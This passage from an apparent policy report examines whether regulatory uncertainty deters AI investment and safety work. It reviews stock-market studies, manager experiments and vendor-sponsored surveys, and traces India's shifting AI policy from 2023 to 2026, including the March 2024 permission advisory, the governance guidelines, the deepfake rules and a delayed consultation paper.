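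### Is uncertainty worse for innovation than regulation?

In April 2026, the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review by Vinals Musquera and Brennen responding to President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws. They concluded that uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself" and that the order could create more uncertainty.

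Vinals Musquera and Brennen call the evidence on regulation mixed. Their main example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in 2018. They report that studies have linked it to lower revenue and less venture funding, and that some companies moved from radical new products to smaller improvements. A paper covering 61 countries found that companies with heavy exposure to EU markets lost an average of 8 per cent of profits and 2 per cent of sales. Small technology companies suffered more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Other studies found growing demand for privacy technology and small gains in consumer trust.

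They are right to be cautious about the GDPR. A fall in European venture funding after 2018 could reflect the cost of the rules, doubts about how regulators would enforce them, or changes in the economy. But they don't apply the same caution to studies of uncertainty. They list falls in research, risk-taking and patents without discussing the finding that bad economic conditions raise many measures of uncertainty. One of their examples concerns uncertain monetary policy, which has little to do with regulation. They also suggest that not knowing how to comply with the GDPR was part of the reason companies became less ambitious, so the same result appears on both sides of the comparison.

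A more consistent effect is also not necessarily a larger one. "Regulation" covers everything from a technical standard that helps products work together to an outright ban, so studies of it were likely to give mixed results. Uncertainty can reduce investment in nearly every study and still do less damage than one badly designed law. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the effects of a clear rule and an unclear one on similar companies, and none of the studies described in the review does this. Stern's device study comes closest, because the same agency became faster after it explained what it wanted.

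The more modest claim, that uncertainty usually delays investment, has good support. Fabrizio's study of states and the studies of climate events and elections all support it, and none of them depends on a raw newspaper count. But the largest listed companies and the fossil-fuel industry are exceptions, and frontier AI resembles both in some respects. The industry consists of very large companies and their partners, and they may want to act before a law arrives.

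The review recommends stable national laws, predictable enforcement and trial schemes in which companies test products under supervision. But an investor who wants only predictability would be equally happy with a firm promise not to regulate. The reason to choose a law instead has to be the harm it prevents, which the innovation studies don't measure.

### AI companies and their share prices

Share prices react quickly, which makes them attractive to researchers studying a technology as new as modern AI. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, scored companies by how much of their analyst calls concerned AI. Shen distinguishes "AI Starters", which are beginning to invest in or use AI and mainly see an opportunity, from "AI Elites", established users and creators of AI that regulators are more likely to target.

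Shares in the companies that talked most about AI returned between 0.67 and 0.99 percentage points a month more than standard models predicted when the calculation gave larger companies more weight. They did worse than other companies' shares when all companies had equal weight. Shen's explanation is that investors in established AI companies demand extra return for the risk of unfavourable rules. If so, regulatory uncertainty makes it more expensive for these companies to raise money.

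Other explanations are possible. Shen separates Starters from Elites mainly by size, and large AI companies differ from small ones in more than their exposure to regulation. High returns can also mean that good news surprised investors. Shen partly addresses this by estimating investors' expected returns from option prices, and finds a smaller but still positive gap of 0.45 to 0.73 points a month. A different method that allows for missing factors gave mostly insignificant results, perhaps because the data covered only 168 months.

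Shen also found that in the ten days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, the companies most exposed to AI did 1.84 per cent worse than the least exposed. The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the most exposed companies did 1.49 per cent better, and this gap shrank when Shen left out small ones. The elections of Trump in 2016 and Biden in 2020 had no significant effect.

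The fall after Biden's order is the closest evidence of how investors judged a US federal AI rule, but it doesn't measure uncertainty. The order made it clearer to companies what the government wanted, so it may have reduced uncertainty while raising the costs that investors expected. Other news could also have affected the result over the ten days, which included the UK's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the study provides no direct evidence about two of the companies that frontier rules mostly concern.

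Studies of state and local AI laws reached a different result. Gies Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025) describes two studies by William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois. They found that investors saw these laws as reducing companies' risk, because companies responded by hiring executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance. The laws were also associated with less innovation, which the researchers attributed largely to inconsistent and unclear requirements. The article gives no effect sizes, and most of the laws dealt with particular misuses of AI, not the training of frontier models. Still, the finding that companies hired these executives after laws passed is rare statistical evidence about a safety input.

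### Why national investment totals don't settle the question

Differences in private AI investment between the United States, Britain, the EU and India may have causes other than regulation, though politicians often credit or blame each government's rules. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and leads by a wide margin, while the EU legislated early and lags, which seems to favour waiting to legislate. Vinals Musquera and Brennen note that Europe has roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, which people often attribute to strict regulation. They also point to Europe's smaller venture capital markets and its patchwork of national legal systems, both of which existed long before the AI Act.

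India has no specific AI law either, yet it attracts far less investment than the United States. Light or unsettled rules are therefore not enough to attract money, and much of the gap must come from other things, such as where the leading developers started and how much capital their investors had.

A few companies can also dominate a country's investment total, so a handful of their decisions could outweigh any effect of policy. Investment totals usually assign a company's funding to the country of its headquarters, even if it spends the money on data centres abroad. An American developer could react to British vagueness by building in Norway instead of Britain, and the American total would stay the same. Causation can run the other way as well, because a government whose economy depends on AI companies has more reason to regulate them lightly.

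Fabrizio's study worked because many states adopted similar policies but differed in how reliably they had kept them. National totals don't allow a similar comparison, because countries differ in their laws, economies and electricity prices all at once.

### Less investment is not the same as less safety

If policy uncertainty leads a developer to cut its research budget by 10 per cent, it might cancel a large training run, which would delay dangerous capabilities and give safety researchers more time. It might instead keep the training run and lay off the people who test its models. An investment study would record the same fall in either case, although the first decision would probably make the public safer and the second less safe.

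The studies of research spending have the same limitation, since company accounts rarely separate safety research from the rest. Someone who wants AI to develop quickly will take the finding that companies invest less under uncertainty as a reason for clear rules, while someone who thinks development is already too fast might welcome the lower investment. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI rules, because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the worst harms could be close to existential.

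Research on medical devices shows the value of measuring safety directly. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA easing its rules for established, moderate-risk devices such as soft contact lenses. The Cato Institute's summary reports evidence that lighter rules can make products safer as well as speed up innovation. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with Europe and found signs that stricter American testing produced valuable information about device quality, although testing also delays new products.

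The findings are compatible if testing is more valuable when nobody yet knows how a product behaves. Rogers accepts that review before sale is compelling for high-risk, groundbreaking products, and a new frontier model is more like those than like a contact lens. Researchers can't yet run a similar study of AI because they don't have comparable records of incidents from before and after a rule change.

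## Experiments and surveys on how firms respond to expected AI rules

Even without incident records, researchers can ask managers how an expected rule would change their plans. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) did this in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, a randomised experiment, so differences between groups of managers could be attributed to what each group had read. The journal version, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues' *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022), reports the same main results, and the 2019 working paper gives the detailed figures.

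### What managers planned after reading about AI rules

The team recruited US managers through SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, in August 2019. They dropped people who were not managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, rushed through the survey, or admitted they had not paid full attention. This left 1,245 managers in healthcare, retail and wholesale, and transport. About 70 per cent were senior or middle managers, and the rest were owners, partners or top executives.

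Everyone first read the same paragraph about how widely companies were using AI. A control group then read that executives would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of any law. Had the control text left out these issues, the other groups might have worried more about safety just because their text mentioned it. The other groups each read about one of four things: the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make companies disclose how their AI systems work and affect people; the plans of the federal agency for their industry; existing law on matters such as negligence and job discrimination; or California's new data privacy law.

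The managers then said how many business processes, from none to ten or more, they would adopt AI in during the following year. They also divided an AI budget among six categories and rated the importance of five ethical issues. The table compares each group with the control group, after adjusting for differences among the managers and among their companies.

| Text that managers read | Processes using AI (average 3.4) | Share of AI budget for strategy (average 14.6%) | Concern about safety and accidents, in standard deviations |
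|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | 0.55 fewer | 3.0 points higher | 0.24 higher |
| Agency for their industry | 0.39 fewer (not significant) | 2.2 points higher (weak evidence) | 0.30 higher |
| Existing law | 0.62 fewer | 2.7 points higher (weak evidence) | 0.25 higher |
| Data privacy law | 0.44 fewer | No clear change | 0.19 higher |

Concern about safety rose most consistently. Concern about privacy, bias and transparency rose only in some groups, and concern about layoffs did not clearly change in any. But the budget question had no category for safety testing, so the experiment can't show whether worried managers would have spent more on it. The extra money for "strategy", which meant fitting AI into the company's business plans, came mostly from the budgets for staff training and AI software, and less training could make accidents more likely.

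Lee and colleagues concluded that rules for a single industry discourage adoption less than a general law does. The evidence is weak, because the two estimates differ by only 0.17 of a process, less than the standard error of either. The difference between small and large companies matters more for AI policy. All four texts reduced planned adoption by roughly a sixth to a fifth at companies with revenue below $10 million, but none had a statistically significant effect at larger companies. This resembles the finding that policy uncertainty hardly affects investment by the largest listed companies.

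### Expected rules are not the same as vague rules

The experiment shows that reading about regulation can make managers more concerned about safety and more cautious about using AI before any new rule applies. It doesn't show the effect of vagueness, because no group read that the government was undecided. Most of the texts about new rules gave 2020 as the expected date. One covered the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Congress was still debating in 2022, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same team. The control group doesn't show how managers respond to a vague policy either, since its members read nothing about regulation and may have believed anything about it.

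Two of the texts come closest to vagueness. In one, transport managers in the agency group read that the road safety regulator preferred voluntary guidance and would keep existing standards until it had revised its framework. They became more concerned about safety and moved 6.8 percentage points of their budget to strategy, without planning to use less AI. Their industry probably explains this result better than the light, unfinished policy does, because transport managers who read about the general law moved 7.7 points and didn't reduce adoption either. Only about 50 managers can have read the road safety text.

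The text about existing law reduced planned adoption the most, though not significantly more than the text about a general law. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI, but it could equally be fear of lawsuits, because the text warned managers that their companies could be liable. Companies still have legal worries when a government passes no AI law, and reminding them of existing laws may discourage adoption as much as announcing a new one.

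### Newer experiments and the limits of stated plans

Later experiments on AI adoption have mostly given companies information about the technology or their competitors, so they do not replicate the 2019 result. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, told half of about 3,000 companies in a Bank of Italy survey how many of their competitors used AI and robots. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,300 companies in twelve EU countries and added figures on AI investment abroad. Researchers could study regulation the same way, by adding an experiment to a central bank's regular survey, which reaches real companies.

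These experiments also help show how far stated plans can be trusted. Managers in the 2019 study answered minutes after reading a text, and their answers had no consequences for them, so some may have said that safety mattered because it seemed the right answer. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on German tax advisers, information about automation raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. It had little effect on whether they clicked to learn more about AI tools, but about 81 per cent were already doing so, which left little room for an increase.

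Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, ran a better test by following German companies for a year after giving some of them information about AI's productivity gains and its use in their industry. Companies that received the information were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This suggests that stated plans are better evidence of what a company will do when they come from people who can carry them out. Most of the managers in the 2019 study were below the top level of their companies, and nobody reported checking what those companies later did.

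Interviews and other workplace studies offer some evidence about safety work itself. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of such studies, found that staff often use regulation to persuade their companies to fund responsible AI work. Upcoming laws, such as the EU's AI Act before it applied, can also help them. The argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. A draft law that sets out duties and penalties would probably persuade a finance director much more than a minister's remark that a law is possible, but the review does not compare the two.

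### What companies tell law firms and software vendors

Surveys cover more countries than the experiments, but companies with something to sell paid for many of them. The law firm Dentons surveyed 450 business leaders in the UK, Ireland and the Middle East for a November 2024 report (Jones, 2024, *AI investment trapped by regulatory uncertainty*). According to Legal IT Insider's *Dentons report*, 69 per cent were delaying important AI investment decisions "due to an expected increase in regulation".

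Dentons attributed this to uncertainty, but a company that knew exactly which strict law was coming, and when, might give the same answer. Dentons also inferred that companies were pausing for years because most expected to spend much more on AI in three years' time than in the next twelve months, but companies could expect that of any improving technology. And 98 per cent of the leaders thought AI would bring in more revenue than human employees by 2042, which suggests that they agreed too readily with the survey's statements.

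A survey from May 2026 asked more directly about uncertainty. The polling firm Harris questioned 900 chief executives of large companies in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells AI software. IT Brief UK's *UK chief executives make AI priority but delay plans* (2026) reports that 51 per cent of the British executives had delayed AI initiatives because of regulatory uncertainty, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. If each country supplied the same number of executives, about 112 were British and the margin of error would be about nine points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise. The figure doesn't show whose rules worried them, since large British companies also sell in the EU, or whether they delayed one small project or most of their spending. The poll also found that 77 per cent of the British executives were more afraid of investing too much in AI than too little, which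 is a reason to delay under any rules.

Amazon, which sells cloud computing, has published several surveys of European businesses. *AI adoption forecast to unleash 600 billion growth in Europe's economy* found that 21 per cent of businesses named legal uncertainty as a significant barrier to digital technology, and that these businesses planned to invest 48 per cent less in technology over three years than others. Among businesses already using several AI technologies, 45 per cent named legal uncertainty as a barrier, so some companies may notice legal problems because they use AI a lot. The later *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* found that 68 per cent of businesses struggled to understand their duties under the AI Act, and that they planned to invest 28 per cent less in AI over the next year than businesses that did understand.

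Neither gap shows that confusion reduces investment. Suppose the Act changed nobody's plans, and each large company plans to spend 100 on AI and each small one 50. If large companies make up 80 per cent of those that understand the Act but only 30 per cent of those that don't, the confused group would still plan to spend 28 per cent less on average.

Survey results also depend on which companies are included and how AI use is defined. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI*, based on 17,000 businesses, put the share using AI at 54 per cent in 2026. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) put it at 20 per cent in 2025, among businesses with at least ten employees. One year's growth is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

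### How a sponsor can tilt a survey

A survey's sponsor can get an answer that suits it without falsifying anything. It can ask about regulation but not other reasons for delay, survey its own customers, or put the most striking number in the headline. Respondents also have reasons to blame regulation. An executive whose AI project failed for lack of skilled staff may prefer to blame the government, and companies that want lighter rules lose nothing by saying that the rules hold them back.

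Law firms and cloud vendors also have different interests. Dentons told readers that a good governance framework would let them invest despite the uncertainty, and law firms sell advice on such frameworks. Womble Bond Dickinson, another law firm, found in *Emerging Tech, Escalating Risks* that most of the organisations it surveyed were continuing to adopt AI, even though many complained of uncertain rules. This contradicts the view that uncertainty stops companies from acting, but law firms also get work from companies that go ahead.

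Amazon published its 28 per cent figure alongside a request for governments to cut compliance costs. In ITPro's *Regulatory uncertainty is holding back AI adoption*, the company's AI policy head, Sasha Rubel, called for clarity about what the EU regulates, yet praised the UK, whose approach the article describes as less clear-cut. This suggests that some complaints about uncertainty are really about strictness. The App Association, a trade group, surveyed 557 small technology companies, 123 of them in Britain, for *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). In the group's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, its president then blamed "European and British regulations on AI" for holding companies back, although Britain had no general AI law.

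Official statistics avoid most of these problems. Eurostat asks companies that have considered AI but don't use it why they don't. In 2025, 53.6 per cent cited unclear legal consequences, behind lack of expertise at 70.3 per cent, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI). But only 11.1 per cent of EU companies were in this group, BCCI adds, so legal doubts helped deter about 6 per cent of all companies. Euronews (2026) gives 7.5 per cent, perhaps because the analysis it used left out companies that already use AI.

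The share citing unclear legal consequences had been 52.5 per cent in 2024, the year the AI Act became law, so early legislation had not removed the doubt. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) attributes much of the uncertainty to the difficulty of turning abstract legal requirements into tests a company can carry out. The surveys rarely separate this doubt from doubt about whether there will be a law at all.

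### Companies that use AI and companies that build it

Nearly all these companies buy or adapt AI that someone else built. If a retailer postpones a chatbot, fewer customers may get bad advice, but the underlying model is no safer. Brookings similarly notes that rules slowing innovation among AI users could still encourage AI producers to invest in neglected areas.

The 2019 experiment gives little sign of users putting pressure on developers, which they could do by refusing to buy models without evidence of testing. Asked who was primarily responsible for ethical problems with AI, 39 per cent of managers named managers like themselves and only 21 per cent named the vendors.

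Frontier developers are too few to appear in a general business survey in useful numbers. A short text about a bill might change a shop manager's view of the law, but OpenAI's policy staff would already know what was in it.

### An experiment that would test vagueness directly

A better experiment would describe the same safety duty to every group and change only what managers know about it. For example, the duty could be to have AI systems tested by outsiders, starting in 2028:

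| Group | What managers read | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | There will be no such duty before 2030 | None |
| Clear duty | The duty is certain and will cost $1 million a year | $1 million |
| Undecided government | There is an even chance of a duty costing $2 million a year | $1 million |
| Unclear requirements | The duty is certain, but its cost is equally likely to be anything up to $2 million a year | $1 million |
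| Regulatory threat | A duty costing $2 million a year will follow unless companies meet a published testing standard | Depends on what companies do |

The three middle groups face the same expected cost, so a difference between them would come from uncertainty rather than stricter rules. Managers would divide a budget that includes safety testing, specialist staff and equipment that is hard to resell. They would also estimate the chance of a law, to check whether they believed the text. A month later, half of the groups expecting a possible or certain duty would read that the government had postponed its decision or the start date. Comparing their new estimates with those of the other half would measure how much a delay reduces the government's credibility.

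The researchers would then need to check what the companies did. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, a registered plan for a study with the Bank of Italy, includes a second survey after twelve months and possible links to official employment records. The same method could show whether companies had hired testers.

If answers varied as much as in 2019, detecting a difference of 0.3 processes between two groups would require about 1,340 managers in each group, more than the entire 2019 sample. That difference is about half the effect of the general law.

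No such sample of frontier developers exists. Researchers could instead give the different texts to individual employees who work on safety, security and policy. Employees might exaggerate if they thought a government would read the results, so the researchers could pay them for accurate forecasts of what their employer would do by a set date. However, the researchers could check only the forecasts about the policy that the government adopted, and a developer might forbid its staff to take part.

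## India: from no law, to a permission rule, to a delayed consultation

Indian policy on AI has changed direction three times since 2023, so companies there have faced the kind of uncertainty that the experiments on managers left out. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around then, however, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) outlined a planned Digital India Act, which referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". For *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, published by the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They concluded that the government had "oscillated" between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, causing some confusion.

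### The permission rule of March 2024

The most direct intervention came on 1 March 2024, when MeitY issued an advisory saying online platforms could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's explicit permission, NDTV reported. Shortly before, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, had called the answer a violation of Indian law.

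Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, thought meaningful compliance was almost impossible. No Indian law defined "undertested" or "unreliable" AI, and neither term had an accepted scientific meaning. Every language model makes mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have concluded that all of them needed permission. Even "platform" was undefined in the Information Technology Act and its rules.

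The legal basis was also doubtful. An advisory explains existing law and has no statutory force, and this one did not name any law that let the ministry demand prior approval. MeitY could still apply pressure indirectly through Section 79 of the Act, which gives intermediaries (companies that carry other people's content) a "safe harbour" from liability for that content if they take certain precautions. A platform that ignored the advisory risked a dispute over whether it had lost this protection. But the rules that set out the precautions were being challenged in 17 court petitions.

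Startups complained that only giant companies could afford the testing and approvals. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted on social media that the permission rule was only for large platforms and would not apply to startups. He also called permission an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue, according to The Wire (2024). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, then exempted platforms in healthcare and agriculture, and described the advisory as advice to test models before launch, not a regulatory framework. Sinha pointed out that if permission protected companies from lawsuits, the exemption denied startups that protection.

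The ministry dropped the permission rule in a revised advisory on 15 March. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, attributes the revision to ambiguities in the first advisory. The ministry still asked companies to prevent bias, warn users that a model's output might be wrong, and label possible deepfakes.

An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the original advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This is one anonymous account, and MeitY had reason to distance itself from an embarrassment, but it fits their wider finding that officials disagreed. MeitY preferred a light touch, a member of the prime minister's economic council wanted "proactive regulatory intervention", and another official thought MeitY was doing too little about the risks. Nobody in authority defended the unclear wording as a way to keep options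 open, and ministers tried to clarify it within days. The episode looks like indecision and hasty drafting rather than deliberate vagueness.

### Guidelines instead of a law

A government subcommittee had drafted a report on AI regulation by November 2024, and MeitY published it for comment in January 2025, receiving more than 2,500 responses. A second committee, which included Mohanty, turned the draft into the *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025. The committee wrote that a separate AI law was "not needed" at that stage because existing laws covered many of the risks. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, which amounts to rejecting the March 2024 approach.

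The guidelines discuss risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. To address this risk, the committee recommended human review of critical decisions, regular testing, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where systems act too fast for people to supervise. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Its action plan sorts these tasks into short, medium and long term but sets no dates.

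Companies would adopt most safety measures voluntarily, but the committee warned that some might become mandatory "as the industry matures". This is a weak threat of regulation. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm adopts voluntary measures because they make a law less likely, whereas the committee hoped they would supply the evidence for binding rules. A company that wants to avoid such rules therefore gains little by adopting the measures, and may have a reason not to publish what it learns from them. The committee relied more on rewards, such as government endorsement, technical help and access to supervised trials with some legal immunity.

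S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, introduced the guidelines as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". Sinha (2025) argued in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that the guidelines left safety largely to the industry and did little more than give India a framework to present at the AI summit it was about to host. In December 2025 the government again told Parliament that a single AI law was not needed at that stage.

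Krishnan's statement is the best evidence that Indian policy was deliberate, but the policy was also partly clear, because the government had chosen not to regulate yet. A company could reasonably expect no general AI law in 2026, but it could not work out which events would change the government's mind.

### Binding rules for deepfakes

Policy on deepfakes developed differently. In November 2023 MeitY issued an advisory asking large social media companies to remove deepfakes within 24 hours of a complaint. The ministry published draft rules on synthetic content, with an explanatory note, in October 2025. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), the final rules appeared on 10 February 2026, took effect ten days later, and cover artificial audio or video that appears authentic and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event.

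The table compares these rules with policy on frontier models, as of December 2026.

| | Deepfakes and similar content | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Are there rules? | Yes | No, though ministers now favour a law |
| What do companies have to do? | Block unlawful content, label synthetic content, and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, or two hours for some sensitive material | Nothing specific; the guidelines recommend testing and human oversight |
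| From when? | 20 February 2026 | No date |
| What if they don't? | They may lose safe harbour | Existing laws may apply |

Large social media companies also have to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. These duties are demanding, but a compliance team can tell what to build and what might happen if the company doesn't comply.

Specific rules have not solved the problem. According to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a commentary for privacy professionals (Nadkarni, 2026), researchers reported in summer 2026 that AI-generated adverts showing child abuse continued to appear on Meta's services even after an investigation focused on India. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a government minister and asked why victims had to go to court over plainly abusive material. These cases show that compliance is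 incomplete, but they do not show whether there would have been more abuse without the rules.

The rules also apply to "intermediaries", a category that fits AI developers badly. When an MP asked in mid-2026 whether chatbots counted as intermediaries, the government answered that it depended on the service and what the system did. The guidelines had already suggested that safe harbour would not cover many systems that generate content themselves. The deepfake rules get their force from the threat of losing safe harbour. That threat may mean little to the companies that train frontier models, because they may never have had the protection, although they might then be directly liable for what their models produce.

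MeitY has meanwhile tried to give its advisories more force. Under draft rules from March 2026, which it revised in April, intermediaries would have to follow the ministry's advisories to keep safe harbour. Each advisory would have to be in writing and state its legal basis and which companies it covered. These requirements would resolve most of Sinha's objections to the 2024 advisory. But the rules would also let the ministry attempt another permission rule without going to Parliament, and this time a company that ignored it could lose safe harbour. AZB & Partners still listed the rules as a draft on 1 July.

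The ministry was already using safe harbour in a similar way. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June 2026, MeitY gave the company three days to explain why it should not face regulatory action and asked it to delay the Indian launch until a consultation ended, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). Nadkarni reports that this led people to ask whether safe harbour had become a way of approving products before launch. An AI developer planning a launch in India could reasonably worry about getting a similar notice, even though this case did not involve an AI model.

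### The turn towards a law, and the missing paper

Official concern about frontier models grew during 2026. On 5 May the securities regulator, SEBI, warned financial companies about AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, naming Anthropic's Mythos, and set up a task force. Three weeks later the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, advised organisations to fix critical vulnerabilities within hours. Both documents advised possible victims of AI-assisted attacks and placed no duties on AI developers.

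On 3 July Krishnan said "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. Asked for a timetable, he said officials could prepare a draft but he could not comment on when a law would come out. Six days later he said MeitY would start consulting interested groups and drafting.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw finally gave a timeline, promising a consultation paper within a month that would focus on safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He also said the industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. By 23 October he was promising the paper in the "coming weeks", and EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he had not explained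 why the government had changed its mind about a law.

Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the delay on 6 December, four weeks after the promised date. The delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption, and officials may well have had to rewrite parts of the paper. But developers now release new models every few weeks, so a ministry that waits for the technology to stop changing may never publish.

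Arrow and Fisher's theoretical argument for waiting is also weak here, because it applies to decisions that are hard to reverse, and a consultation paper doesn't commit the government to anything. Responses from companies and researchers would give the ministry information it might not get by waiting.

The delay has probably done little harm to the ministry's credibility so far. One-month delays are common in government, and Krishnan had never promised a date for the law itself. But this was the first step towards an Indian AI law to be given a date, and one of the easiest, because it needed no vote in Parliament. If the ministry misses a second date, companies will have more reason to ignore a third.

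### Agile or unpredictable?

In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) saw the withdrawal of the permission rule as agile. The government had listened to complaints, corrected itself in two weeks and trusted companies to balance innovation and risk, while making clear that "the hammer will be nearby" if deepfakes and misinformation spread. Nachiappan considered this better than copying rules from richer countries.

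The government's later handling of deepfakes supports Nachiappan's view. It started with a non-binding request, published a draft, took comments and then passed rules with much shorter deadlines. The government thus carried out the threat he had described, against the harm it had named.

His account is less convincing for frontier models. The government corrected its own mistake but did not replace the permission rule with a better way of checking models before release. A clearer rule could have kept the aim of testing, for example by requiring developers above a certain size to send the ministry their test results. The revised advisory instead concentrated on labels and warnings. Warning users that a chatbot may be wrong helps them be careful but doesn't make the model safer.

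Sinha's main criticism of the Indian approach in 2025 was its reliance on self-regulation. Mohanty and Sahu were more worried about its inconsistency, and recommended that the government state the purpose of each rule and make clear who must obey it. Neither they nor most of the people they interviewed, including those from civil society, wanted a comprehensive law straight away, and none of the industry representatives supported a separate AI law. One warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". The industry was not united, since Microsoft had publicly called for laws on highly capable models, but the government was hardly evading public demand when it decided not to legislate in 2024.

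For frontier developers, the evidence favours the critics' account of unpredictability. Between April 2023 and December 2026, the Indian government made only one demand about releasing untested models. The demand lasted two weeks and had a doubtful legal basis, and ministers exempted more companies each time they explained it. Developers that prepared for it wasted their money, since they would have lost nothing by waiting.

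### What happened to investment

Nachiappan wrote that regulatory confusion had not deterred investors, and pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian companies Reliance and Tata. But Nvidia announced them in September 2023, six months before the permission rule, so they aren't evidence of how investors reacted to the rule. They show only that the mixed signals of April 2023 did not deter these companies.

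A rule that lasted two weeks is unlikely to have affected data centres, which take years to plan. It is more likely to have affected product launches. Startups said the rule could kill them, but neither Sinha nor Nachiappan names a company that applied for permission, postponed a model or moved abroad. Nachiappan expected the reversal to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring untested models to India, which would have both increased investment and reduced caution.

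Much of the spending clearly linked to Indian AI policy is government money. In March 2024, the same month as the advisory, the government launched the IndiaAI Mission with $1.3 billion over five years. By August 2025 it was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates. It also chose four startups to build Indian foundation models and agreed to cover up to a quarter of their computing costs. In October 2026 Vaishnaw announced a first tender for 5,000 more chips on a five-year supply agreement. These subsidies make it harder to detect any harm from uncertain rules, because a startup that gets subsidised chips may accept a legal risk that would deter it elsewhere.

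American policy may have influenced these plans more than India's own policy did. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government began working on domestically controlled AI infrastructure after the US government cut off foreign users' access to an Anthropic model in June 2026.

### What happened to safety work

India has built AI safety institutions without an AI law. The government set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute to research risks, test systems and draft standards, and in April 2026 it created a high-level group to coordinate AI policy between ministries. According to Nadkarni's summary of a July 2026 progress report to Parliament, there were 13 supported projects on responsible AI, in areas such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. This work is useful, but it mostly concerns how AI affects its users. In the summary,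 Nadkarni mentions no pre-release test of a foreign frontier model and no change a developer made because of the institute's findings.

Incident reporting is further behind. The guidelines call for preparing a national incident database in the short term and launching it in the medium term, and the database does not appear in Nadkarni's list of achievements either. Reporting would be voluntary and free from penalties, which should encourage small companies to report honest mistakes, but a developer could still keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss. For three years India collected little systematic evidence of what was going wrong, so it gave up one benefit that waiting was supposed to bring.

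The strictest duties fall on companies that use AI. Since February 2025, SEBI has held the stock exchanges, brokers and other firms it regulates responsible for all consequences of the AI output they rely on, whether they built the system or bought it. A broker that buys a system therefore has reason to ask the vendor for test results. Indian rules could affect developers this way, but only if customers have enough bargaining power to get those results, and a single Indian broker has little with OpenAI or Google.

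No available evidence shows that Indian policy led any frontier developer to test more or less. Small effects could easily have gone unnoticed, since nobody outside the companies records how much testing they do for each country. But the same developers also sell in the United States and the EU, so Indian policy was probably a minor influence at most.

### Elections, foreign models and industrial policy

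Motives other than deliberate vagueness can explain much of this history. Voting in India's general election began on 19 April 2024, seven weeks after the permission rule. In the advisory, which followed a chatbot's remark about the prime minister, MeitY told platforms not to threaten the electoral process. The approaching election explains the hurry and the focus on political content, but not why MeitY dropped the permission rule before voting began, or why ministers wanted a law in 2026, with no general election due until 2029.

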